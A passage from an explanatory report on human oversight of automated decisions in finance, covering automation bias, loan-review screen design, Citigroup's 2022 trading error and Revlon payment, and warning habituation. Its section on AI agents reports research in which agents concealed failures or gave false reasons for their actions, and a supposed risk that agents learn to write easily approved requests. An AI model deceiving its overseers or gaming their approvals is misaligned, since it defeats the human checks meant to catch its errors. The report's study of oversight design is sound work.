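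Bainbridge also worried that automation would erode skill. Operators learn a process by controlling it and seeing the results. If software takes over, the next generation may never acquire the knowledge needed to spot a fault, and those who have it will lose some through lack of use. The Business Today column applies a similar argument to credit analysts and claims specialists, who used to learn judgement by doing junior work that firms now automate first. A reviewer who has never assessed a loan from scratch has little to compare the recommendation with. This problem develops over years, so a test of today's reviewers, most of whom learned the job before the software arrived, would not reveal it.

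*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), a June article in American Banker, reported that bank leaders and industry observers were starting to worry about bored, "glazed-eyed workers" who fail to see the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time. The article is evidence that banks recognise the problem, but it does not show how many mistakes their reviewers miss.

### Why practice does not cure it

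Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that practice alone does not remove automation bias, so a bank can't count on experience alone to correct it in reviewers. They argued that automation bias and complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works, both depend on where people direct their attention.

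Complacency appears when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers at a simulated flight console steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges. They missed many of the software's failures, especially if its reliability had been constant. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all the failures. Evidently they could see the failures, but had been attending to the manual tasks. For a reviewer, the competing tasks might be answering customers' emails or completing the compliance form.

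Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" only for the effect of incorrect advice and call the effect of missing advice "complacency", though other researchers count both as automation bias. Attention matters in both. A reviewer may not open the payslip because the light is green. She may also open it and look at the figure without taking it in, and the log would still show that she had checked. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which people looked at the information that contradicted the software and followed the software anyway.

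Practice doesn't help because people who use a reliable system learn not to check it. Suppose the software is wrong in one case in 100 and a reviewer sees 50 cases a day. If she checks everything carefully, she will find an error about every second day, and the other 99 checks will have made no difference. If she stops checking, her days become easier and nothing seems to go wrong, because a bad loan takes months to default and a wrong refusal leaves no trace. Almost all her experience suggests that she was right to trust the software.

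*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments that showed a similar pattern. People who used AI that gave direct answers tended to rely on it more over time, and this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. Formats that supported people's own deliberation carried less of this risk.

This need not contradict the accounting research, where Hartmann and Weißenberger found that practice at a task clearly improved accuracy and that professional experience tended to. Participants in that research mostly made judgements without software that proposed an answer. An experienced analyst is probably better at judging a difficult loan once she decides to examine it, but her experience does much less to make her examine it when software that has been right all week has already proposed an answer.

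### When one remedy worsens another problem

When a case contains too much information, software can do more of the work, for example by summarising the file and proposing a decision. A NASA talk on automation argues that the more a system does, the greater the benefits when it works and the greater the problems when it fails. A reviewer who reads only the summary has less to keep in mind, but she is also less likely to see what it left out. The talk suggests that transparency, meaning information about what the system is doing, can reduce the harm without giving up the benefits. In a bank, however, an explanation would add text to each file.

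Handing the work back to people from time to time is a remedy for complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent the decline in monitoring. It also keeps skills in use, which would address Bainbridge's concern. But if a reviewer with 500 cases handled one in ten by hand and spent 8.4 minutes on each, those 50 cases would fill her whole day and leave no time for the other 450.

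The firm could instead let software settle the easy cases. Suppose 450 of the 500 are easy and take the reviewer 30 seconds each, or 225 minutes. She has 195 minutes left for the 50 hard ones, just under four minutes each. Without the easy cases, she would have 8.4 minutes for each hard one. But a manager who notices that she now closes only 50 files a day may send her hard cases from other teams. At 200 a day, she would have 2.1 minutes for each, less than before, and every file would be difficult.

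Giving a bored reviewer other work, such as answering customers' questions while she monitors payments, puts her in the position of the volunteers at the flight console, who missed the software's failures when they had something else to do, though she may find the job more bearable.

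## How should a case be laid out on the screen?

A reviewer who has 8.4 minutes for a hard file can still spend most of that time looking for information. For example, the applicant whose repayments would reach about 42% of her income, just over the bank's 40% cap, might have a file with 40 fields spread over four tabs, in the order the bank's databases store them. Her income would be on the first tab, her existing repayments on the third and the new instalment on the fourth. The reviewer would have to remember the cap, which is in a policy document.

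A redesigned screen could show these figures in one comparison, mark missing or conflicting data, and leave space for facts the model did not use. This redesign is an untested illustration. Human-factors research gives a reason for each change, but each could also hide something.

### Figures that belong together

Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell's *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (1995) gives the reason for the comparison. They argue that a display should put pieces of information close together if a person has to combine them in her head. Closeness can mean position on the screen, a shared colour, a connecting line, or a single shape that merges several values. Close neighbours can distract her when she needs to concentrate on one value, so packing all 40 fields together would also go against the principle.

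In 1979 the accounting researcher Shane Moriarity drew companies' financial ratios as cartoon faces. Accounting students and practising accountants told failing companies from sound ones better with the faces than with the ratios. But the faces don't show exact figures, so a reviewer who worked from them alone couldn't check the numbers or explain a refusal to a customer.

For the loan, a small table puts the figures together and keeps each one readable, so the reviewer doesn't have to hold four numbers in working memory. The table has two columns because the application form and the payslip in this file show different incomes.

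| Per month | Application form | Payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €3,000 | €3,150 |
| Existing repayments | €900 | €900 |
| New instalment | €350 | €350 |
| Cap (40% of income) | €1,200 | €1,260 |
| Remaining margin | −€50 | +€10 |

The loan exceeds the cap if the reviewer uses the income on the form, but not if she uses the income on the payslip. On the old screen the payslip was an attachment, so a reviewer who worked only from the fields would have refused the loan. Now she can see both figures and phone the customer to ask whether the extra €150 is a pay rise or one month's overtime.

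The table could hide any information it leaves out. Because the cap is a share of income, an applicant at the cap who earns €1,200 has €720 left to live on, while one who earns €6,000 has €3,600, and both have a margin of zero. Another row could show the money left over, but adding a row for every similar concern would eventually bring back all 40 fields.

### From a figure to its meaning

Showing the margin also spares the reviewer some interpretation. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around her, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together for her goals, and projecting what will happen next. The 40 fields support only perception, whereas the margin supports understanding. To project, the reviewer also needs dates. For example, if a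 car loan that costs the applicant €250 a month ends in two months, the applicant's monthly repayments will then fall to €1,000, leaving a margin of €200 even on the lower income.

Understanding and projection both go wrong if the underlying facts are wrong. Jones and Endsley (1996) analysed aviation incident reports and found that in about three-quarters of the failures of situation awareness, the crew had not perceived information, either because it wasn't available or because they missed it. That is a reason to mark gaps and conflicts prominently. On the redesigned screen, an empty income field would show "not supplied" instead of a zero, and conflicting values would both appear with their sources. These marks would sit beside the figures, since people learn to dismiss pop-ups.

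Marking conflicts makes the unmarked fields look verified. The software can detect a conflict only where it has two sources, and it would miss a forged payslip that matches the form. A reviewer who used to be mildly suspicious of every figure might now suspect only the marked ones, which would be another form of automation bias.

Endsley's theory is about situations that change while a person watches them, such as flying an aircraft, so it fits a trader's screen better than a loan file, which barely changes during the review. If a trader means to sell 1,000 shares and the ticket shows 10,000, she may overlook the extra zero. She is more likely to notice if the ticket also shows that the firm, which owns 1,000 shares, would end up owing 9,000 shares.

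The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that researchers could easily reason in a circle by inferring poor situation awareness from an error and then blaming the error on it. The three levels of situation awareness are more useful as a checklist for designers than as an explanation of why a reviewer missed something.

### Summary first, detail on request

The table and its marks cover only a few of the 40 fields. Designers often handle the rest with progressive disclosure, which shows a summary first and the detail on request. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, wrote in 2006 that the first screen should contain everything people frequently need, and that designs with more than two levels usually work badly because people get lost. On the redesigned screen, the reviewer would see the comparison first and open the remaining fields with one click.

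The reviewer may never click to open the hidden fields. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. A reviewer has a professional duty that shoppers lack, so she would surely do better. But if field 31 records that the applicant's employment contract ends in three months, she would have had to page past it on the old screen, whereas on the new one she can approve the loan without it ever appearing.

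People also tend to treat a display as complete. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, describe experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated the chances of various failures from a diagram of possible causes. People largely ignored causes that the researchers left out of the diagram, and a reminder to consider causes that weren't shown only partly corrected this. Technical experts made the same mistake. In Smith's study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people given no diagram.

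Smith's result is a problem for the redesign because a tidy summary that omits something important could leave a reviewer worse off than assembling the case herself. The bank can reduce this risk by having the software move a hidden field to the top when it could change the outcome, for example when a contract ends before the loan does.

The same evidence supports showing facts the model did not use in a separate place. A panel next to the comparison could hold the end date of the car loan and anything the customer has said about her situation, which the German online forms had no box for. Software can list exactly which fields a set of fixed rules uses. When a model has learned from data, the bank knows which inputs it received but not necessarily how much each one mattered.

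The panel also has weaknesses. If it is empty, the reviewer may assume there is nothing to add, even though nobody asked the customer. The reviewer may also count something twice, for example by treating a long record of punctual payments as a point in the applicant's favour when the outside credit score already reflects it. And an adviser can enter a bad gut feeling in a free-text box as easily as a severance agreement, so the panel should at least show where each fact came from.

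### Showing the limits that govern the loan

A rule that brings hidden fields to the top works only for problems that somebody foresaw, whereas Vicente and Rasmussen designed their approach for unforeseen ones. Rasmussen's research group in Denmark had reviewed accidents in nuclear plants and air transport, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators met situations that designers had not anticipated. The couple living on severance money were an unanticipated case for the German bank's software.

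One approach is to display a system's constraints, the relationships that hold as long as it works properly, alongside the individual readings. Vicente and Rasmussen's example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Operators judged the amount of cooling water from the level in one vessel, which normally worked. Once the water began to boil, the vessel was mainly full of steam, but they still concluded that they had plenty of water. A display that related temperature to pressure could have shown them that the water had reached boiling point.

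An income field is a similar sign. It usually indicates whether someone can repay, but it fails for a couple who will live on savings for ten months. What matters is that a household's money lasts until it has repaid the loan. Suppose the severance payment is €40,000, and living costs plus the new instalment come to €2,500 a month. After ten months the couple have €15,000 left and the pension starts. A month-by-month chart would show their balance staying above zero. The table with the 40% cap would show no income and a broken limit, so the main feature of the redesigned screen would be misleading for this couple.

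Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish three ways of working: practised skill, rules that familiar signs trigger, and reasoning from an understanding of the system. They offer one design principle for each, and all three have a use in the loan file:

- To support skill, people should be able to act directly on what they see. The reviewer could drag the length of the loan and watch the margin change. If a longer term cuts the instalment from €350 to €280, the margin goes from −€50 to +€20. The control could hide the extra interest the customer will pay, and it gives a reviewer under pressure an easy way to make almost any loan fit.
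- To support rules, each sign should correspond to one condition. The German traffic light broke this principle, because red could mean that the customer couldn't afford the loan or that her income field was empty. Two different marks would prompt two different responses.
- To support reasoning, the display should represent the work as a hierarchy that runs from purposes down to parts. For a loan, the purpose at the top might be that the household can repay without hardship. Below it would come the flow of money in and out, and below that the accounts and payslips. The reviewer can go up a level to see why a figure matters, or down to see what it rests on.

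The comparison with a power plant has limits. Vicente and Rasmussen count an organisation's policies as constraints, so the 40% cap qualifies, but a bank can change its cap, unlike the boiling point of water at a given pressure. Households also cut their spending, borrow from relatives and lose their jobs. The line on the couple's chart depends on the assumption that they spend a steady amount, which a smooth line makes easy to forget.

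Researchers have started to apply these methods to finance. In 2003, Achonu and Jamieson used this approach to analyse portfolio management, the work of choosing and balancing investments. *Understanding automated financial trading using work domain analysis* models automated trading from the investor's side and calls finance "largely unexplored in the human factors literature". The University of Waterloo lists a project that used ecological interface design to develop changes for financial trading, with a trading firm among its partners.

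A designer can use a model of how trading works to choose what to put on a screen, but the model doesn't show that traders decide better with that screen. The evidence from loan officers and bankers is mostly about how much information they received. Moriarity's study of accountants is an exception because it varied the form of the information. No study described here has given working credit staff a redesigned loan file and counted the errors they caught.

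### What reviewers ask for

The principles so far concern how the reviewer processes information, but she also has to want to do the work. Sterz and colleagues made fitting intentions one of their four conditions for effective oversight. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asking people who had just overseen an AI system what would help them. Each workshop had three students or researchers in psychology or computer science with grading experience. Participants had 20 minutes to check the system's marks for 82 exam answers, which is under 15 seconds each, and later designed a better interface on paper.

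Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's mark, but they soon decided that this was hopeless. One participant said they had started this way partly because the layout looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old habits. Participants found it more satisfying to concentrate on a subset, such as unusual answers or students whom the AI had marked just below the pass line.

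Faas and colleagues drew four requirements from the discussions. Participants wanted to understand their role and responsibilities, understand what the AI could do and how it reached its marks, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with colleagues and with the AI. The researchers combined these requirements with a theory of good work from organisational psychology to produce twelve points for designers to consider.

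| Good work is | Points to consider | Example from the paper designs |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline students |
| Possible to master | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | A button to change a mark but none to accept it |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Saving an answer for later; sorting and filtering |
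| Relational | Relations with colleagues, with the people affected and with the AI | Sharing odd answers; adding comments for students |
| Tolerable | Manageable load; clear division of tasks | Asking the AI to mark again instead of correcting it by hand |

A loan desk could easily adopt some of these ideas, such as starting with applicants whose margin is close to zero, where a few euros decide the outcome and the reviewer's attention matters most. Leaving out the "accept" button would be much harder. Two of the groups didn't include a decision on each answer because they didn't want to feel obliged to grade everything, but the ICO's draft guidance expects a person to consider every decision that a firm describes as having human involvement. A British lender that copied this design would have to treat decisions on unopened files as automated.

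Faas and colleagues present the twelve points as things to reflect on, because they can conflict. For example, giving the AI a human-like character might make the work less lonely but also make the reviewer more inclined to believe the AI. None of the study's 12 participants used the finished designs, so the study provides evidence about what people want from an interface, but not about whether it would help them catch more errors.

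### What a better interface could not fix

A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), put some of these ideas into practice. It followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The assistant had 2,493 exchanges with 159 students, and each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

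In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other and send messages to students. They also received responses to their comments, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect those comments. The tutors particularly valued the filter, which let them choose what to review, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, though all but one rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so, perhaps because sharing had made them notice what was missing.

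One of the two remaining problems was that the tutors still couldn't see whether their work mattered, because the researchers had used their comments to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues argue that this was a fault in how the oversight worked that no screen could fix. A loan reviewer is in a similar position if she never learns whether the couple she approved despite a red light repaid. The bank could add a page that shows her, but it would first have to record the outcome and link it to her decision.

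The other problem was that nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Tutors noticed that their comments contradicted each other and asked for a common standard. An interface can display a standard and show where colleagues disagree, but someone with authority has to set the standard. If a bank has never decided whether ten months of savings can stand in for an income, two reviewers using the same well-designed screen may reach opposite decisions about the couple without either breaking the bank's policy.

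The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and the researchers studied their experience of the work but did not measure how many faults they found. The tutors also reviewed conversations after they had ended, which is closer to monitoring a bank's automated decisions than to approving a loan.

### Charts or a chat window

An AI assistant that answers questions about a file is another way to spare the reviewer from searching through the 40 fields. Instead of opening tabs, the reviewer types "What are her monthly repayments?" and reads the reply. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Each manager completed three increasingly complex tasks using either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both of which used the same invented factory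 data.

On the easiest task, finding the day with the lowest consumption, chatbot users took 81 seconds on average and scored 93% for accuracy, while dashboard users took 118 seconds and scored 86%. On the hardest task, chatbot users were slower (380 seconds against 339) and less accurate (47% against 50%), but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Across all three tasks, neither tool was reliably more accurate. Chatbot users rated the work as less demanding on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, though the gap narrowed as the tasks became harder.

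Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot saves people the effort of learning to use a dashboard, but gives its answers one after another. To compare several answers, people must scroll back or remember them, whereas a dashboard keeps them in view, which fits the proximity principle. The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answers alone than on the dashboard, but they were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check it with another analytical tool.

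The study has some weaknesses as a guide for lenders. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the effects of practice and difficulty are hard to separate. The two harder tasks had no single correct answer, so accuracy there means agreement with the researchers' scoring. The study also didn't measure how often managers noticed that the chatbot was wrong, which a loan reviewer would need to do. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about choosing tools by how they feel to use. Bank staff asked which version was less tiring might well pick the chatbot, even for files where it helped them no more than the charts did.

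Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, though they did not test a combination. In the loan file, the comparison table could stay in view while the reviewer asks the assistant to find the payslip line that the €3,150 came from. The table should remain the starting point, because an assistant that only answers questions can help only with what she thinks to ask. A reviewer who sees "not supplied" beside the couple's income has a reason to ask what they will live on.

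## Why do people click through warnings and approval requests?

A mark such as "not supplied" helps only if the reviewer takes it in before she moves on. Firms use warnings and approval requests to make her stop, but people often dismiss those too. Two expensive errors at the American bank Citigroup show how this happens. Both involved conventional software, not AI, but they are useful examples because regulators and a court later established which warnings appeared and how staff responded.

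### Citigroup's trade of 2 May 2022

Two notices from British regulators, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), describe how the first error happened. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. A client's trade was going to leave Citigroup's London trading arm exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader tried to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk. The order form accepted either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

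The trader checked the size before clicking "Execute", but looked at only one field on the screen. That field normally multiplied the units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 messages in a single list, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 that reported hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest reported soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. The order had triggered the desk's soft limit of $100 million on the total value of an order, but that warning was at the bottom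 of the list, and because of the missing price it showed only that the software could not find the total.

The trader clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, the final confirmation, which showed that 291 orders worth about $196 billion in total were still going ahead.

The FCA gives two figures for the amount the bank's controls blocked, $248 billion and $255 billion, because the controls acted at different points.

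| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Passed to the trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected there, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent for trading | 284 | $189bn |

The $255 billion is the sum of the two amounts stopped before trading began. Controls in the trading system then suspended another 242 orders, worth $163 billion, while they were being carried out. The software was also selling in small slices over the day, so the bank had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled everything at 09:10. One European index had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

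The staff responsible for monitoring the bank's trades had not caught the error. The usual team was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. Instead, it phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

The FCA fined Citigroup's trading arm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. Both regulators criticised the pop-up for mixing hard and soft blocks in one list and for letting traders override the soft ones without reading them. They were more concerned that no hard block limited the total value of the London order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and the FCA found that it would have stopped the whole order. The bank added one, set at $4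 billion, eleven days after the incident.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking business, was the agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it was due to send them about $7.8 million in interest. Judge Jesse Furman described what happened next in his February 2021 trial ruling.

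Some lenders were leaving the loan, and the bank's software had no simple way to remove them. As a workaround, staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, which would send every lender their interest. To keep the principal, the sum originally lent, from leaving the bank, they had to redirect it to an internal account by entering that account in three fields, called "principal", "front" and "fund".

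Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. The maker, who entered it, filled in only the "principal" field. The checker and the approver, a senior manager, reviewed the entry and saw nothing wrong, because all three wrongly believed that this field was enough to keep the principal in the bank. The software then showed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning did not give the amount or mention that the money included the principal. The same warning would have been correct for the payment they intended, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank. They continued, and nearly $900 million of Citibank's own money went to the lenders along with the interest. The bank discovered the mistake the next day.

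Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeal court overturned that ruling in September 2022, according to *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (Hill, 2022). The judges held that the repayment was surprising enough that a prudent investor would have phoned Citibank, and that the loan wasn't due for another three years. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

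In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit appeals court attributed the transfer to "a ministerial error in administering a computer program". That explanation was enough to settle who owned the money, but a bank that wants to avoid a repeat needs to know why three people made the same error.

### Warnings that have become routine

People respond less to a signal each time it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation is more specific than complacency, in which a reviewer stops checking software because it has been reliable. A habituated reviewer may still be careful about the work but no longer take in the warning.

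The PRA found earlier signs of habituation on the same London desk. In November 2020 a trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent the order. The trader explained that the desk often received this pop-up because of problems with market data. This time a software update had mistakenly applied clients' price limits to the bank's own orders, and Citigroup suffered a minor loss. Internal auditors had reported that August that managers weren't monitoring whether staff overrode soft blocks appropriately. The bank therefore had no good way of noticing if its traders had started dismissing warnings by reflex. Neither regulator measured how often the trader in the 2022 incident had seen the pop-up, so habituation is a likely explanation for that click but not established.

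The experimental evidence comes mostly from computer security. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 2014) tested how people respond to dialog boxes, which is closer than a brain scan to measuring how well they make decisions. Participants answered the same dialog repeatedly until the researchers changed a piece of text inside it. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change after heavy repetition was about a third of the share after light repetition. Designs that delayed people from closing the box helped, although some became less effective with repetition.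 Two designs that made people interact with the text itself did not lose their effect.

A trading screen could apply this by asking the trader to type the total before sending an unusually large order. Someone who has to type "196 billion" will probably notice that she meant 58 million. But the experiment was an artificial task with nothing at stake, and it doesn't show what happens after a year. If the software asked for the total on every order, traders would learn to copy the figure without thinking, so the bank would have to limit the request to rare cases.

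People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only a third of Firefox's warnings about the same problem. The two browsers' users may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that a warning's design matters as well as how often people see it.

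### Ranking the alerts and blocking the worst

Citigroup's pop-up made it hard for the trader to find the message that mattered. The 65 hard-block messages required no decision, because the software was going to cancel those orders anyway. Most of the others concerned individual shares, and the one warning about the order as a whole came last.

The bank had already met this problem in 2018, when the screen on which staff monitored rejected orders didn't rank alerts by value or urgency. Staff worked through the alerts in sequence, so they didn't see one about half of a paired order until after the day's closing auction, and the bank lost $2.7 million. Its review concluded that the screen should rank alerts by size and show which ones needed attention before the auction.

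Hospitals provide better evidence than banks on ranking warnings by severity, because their prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and logs their responses. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug-checking service. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's rate was partly due to making those alerts hard stops. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, so the study supports ranking but doesn't show how much of the gap ranking caused.

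The main advantage of a hard block is that it works even if nobody reads it, but it can also stop something that should go ahead. In a randomised trial, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a near-hard stop on prescribing an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors withdrew the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. In trading, a hard block on a legitimate order could leave the bank exposed while prices move, so somebody needs the authority to release the order quickly.

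The level of a hard block also affects which errors it stops. Citigroup's hard limit at the time was $2 billion for each share order. The 291 orders that got through were all within it, but they totalled $196 billion. The new limit of $4 billion covers the total, but is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. An order with one extra zero would have been worth $580 million and would have passed either hard limit. Only the $100 million soft limit would have caught that mistake, and only if the trader read the warning. A bank that adds a hard block for catastrophic errors therefore still needs soft warnings that people can use for ordinary ones.

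Limits can also become outdated. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, the bank raised the threshold for suspending trading in a share from a 5% price move to a 15% move. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. The FCA found that the original setting would have reduced the amount sold.

### Amounts and independent checks

The warning in the Revlon case should have shown the maker that about $900 million was about to leave the bank, an amount obviously wrong for an interest payment.

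The London trade shows that displaying an amount may not be enough to prevent a mistaken approval. The final confirmation gave the correct total for the remaining orders, and the trader still approved it, having already checked a field that seemed to show the right figure and dismissed one pop-up. The trader eventually found the mistake in a different system, on a screen that tracked the bank's overall exposure. When the trader opened it at 09:07, they expected a position of $1.075 billion that would gain if the market rose. It showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. The trader noticed the error because they had a specific expectation to compare the figure with.

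A better confirmation could show "$196 billion" next to the desk's $100 million limit or the size of its usual orders. This is a reasonable inference from the case, but neither the dialog-box experiment nor the hospital studies tested it with sums of money.

The Revlon payment also had two more people checking it than the London trade did. But the checker and approver shared the wrong belief about the software held by the person who entered the payment, so their reviews were not independent and the entry looked correct to them. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second person helps in a simulated cockpit. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated system failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

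Giving each checker a separate source is more promising than adding another checker. For the Revlon payment, someone who had never seen the payment screen could have worked out from the loan agreement how much the lenders were due, and the software could have compared that figure, $7.8 million, with the amount about to leave. The comparison would have caught the error even if nobody at the bank understood the three fields. This check takes more work than a signature because the amount has to be calculated twice, and it fails if both people work from the same incorrect document.

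Even the lenders relied on Citibank's checks. Judge Furman thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to believe that such a sophisticated bank had sent the money by accident.

### When an AI agent asks permission

AI agents often stop and ask a person to approve their next action, which puts that person in much the same position as the trader with the final confirmation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users approve request after request and stop paying close attention. It also points out that users have to pursue their own goals with the agent while supervising it. For example, a manager who wants her invoices paid today must also look for reasons not to pay them.

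Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. In a separate analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

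A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show rubber-stamping. If five of an agent's 100 requests would do harm, a user who approves 93 may have refused all five and two harmless ones, or refused seven harmless ones and approved all five harmful ones. A firm can't tell which happened unless it knows which requests were harmful. The figure also comes from programmers, who can often undo a bad code change, whereas a manager may not be able to recover a payment.

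The weaknesses of Citigroup's screens could easily reappear in an agent's approval requests. Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices asks to pay a supplier €124,000. If the request reads "Allow the payment tool to run?", it leaves out the amount, as the Revlon warning did. A better request would give the amount and the supplier's name, and note that the last six invoices were for about €12,400 each and that the bank account is new. Software can easily supply those facts from the company's records.

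It matters that the details a manager checks come from the records and not from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures or gave false reasons for their actions. An agent that has misread an invoice will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, so a manager who reads only the summary is no more independent than the Revlon checker. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

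They also propose reducing the number of requests. A firm can define in advance what an agent may do without asking, let software check whatever doesn't need judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews them together. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its coding agent to a restricted area of the computer cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. A manager who sees fewer requests has less opportunity to get used to them.

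A batch of 349 payments is easier to approve than 349 separate requests, but it is also easier to approve without reading, a risk the London trade illustrates. The request should therefore put the total and the most unusual payments at the top. If a firm lets an agent make payments of up to €1,000 without asking, it also needs a limit on the total. Otherwise, a faulty agent could make 500 such payments and spend €500,000 without a single request, just as 291 orders passed Citigroup's limit for individual shares.

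Mitchell and colleagues add a concern that doesn't arise with conventional software. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train it further on them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests, which would make users even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, not something they have observed, and report no experiments on their remedies.

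Singapore has gone further than most countries in working out how financial firms should control AI agents. In July 2026 its central bank, MAS, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it covers what an agent has authority to do, how a firm assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and which records the firm keeps. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the framework is needed because agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice.

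The London trade supports that reasoning. The 284 alerts about large orders arrived within six seconds, too fast for anyone to assess. A check that runs before the action can hold it until a person has looked, as a hard block on the total would have done. But the framework is a proposal, and Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS has not committed to making it mandatory.

Cost will also influence where firms place these checks. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. MongoDB sells to firms that build such systems, so he has an interest in less review. But he sensibly suggests that a bank should be able to explain which risk each approval step controls, and check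 whether people ever change the outcome there. Citigroup could have asked these questions about its pop-up in 2020, when its auditors found that nobody was monitoring the overrides.

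## Do explanations help reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

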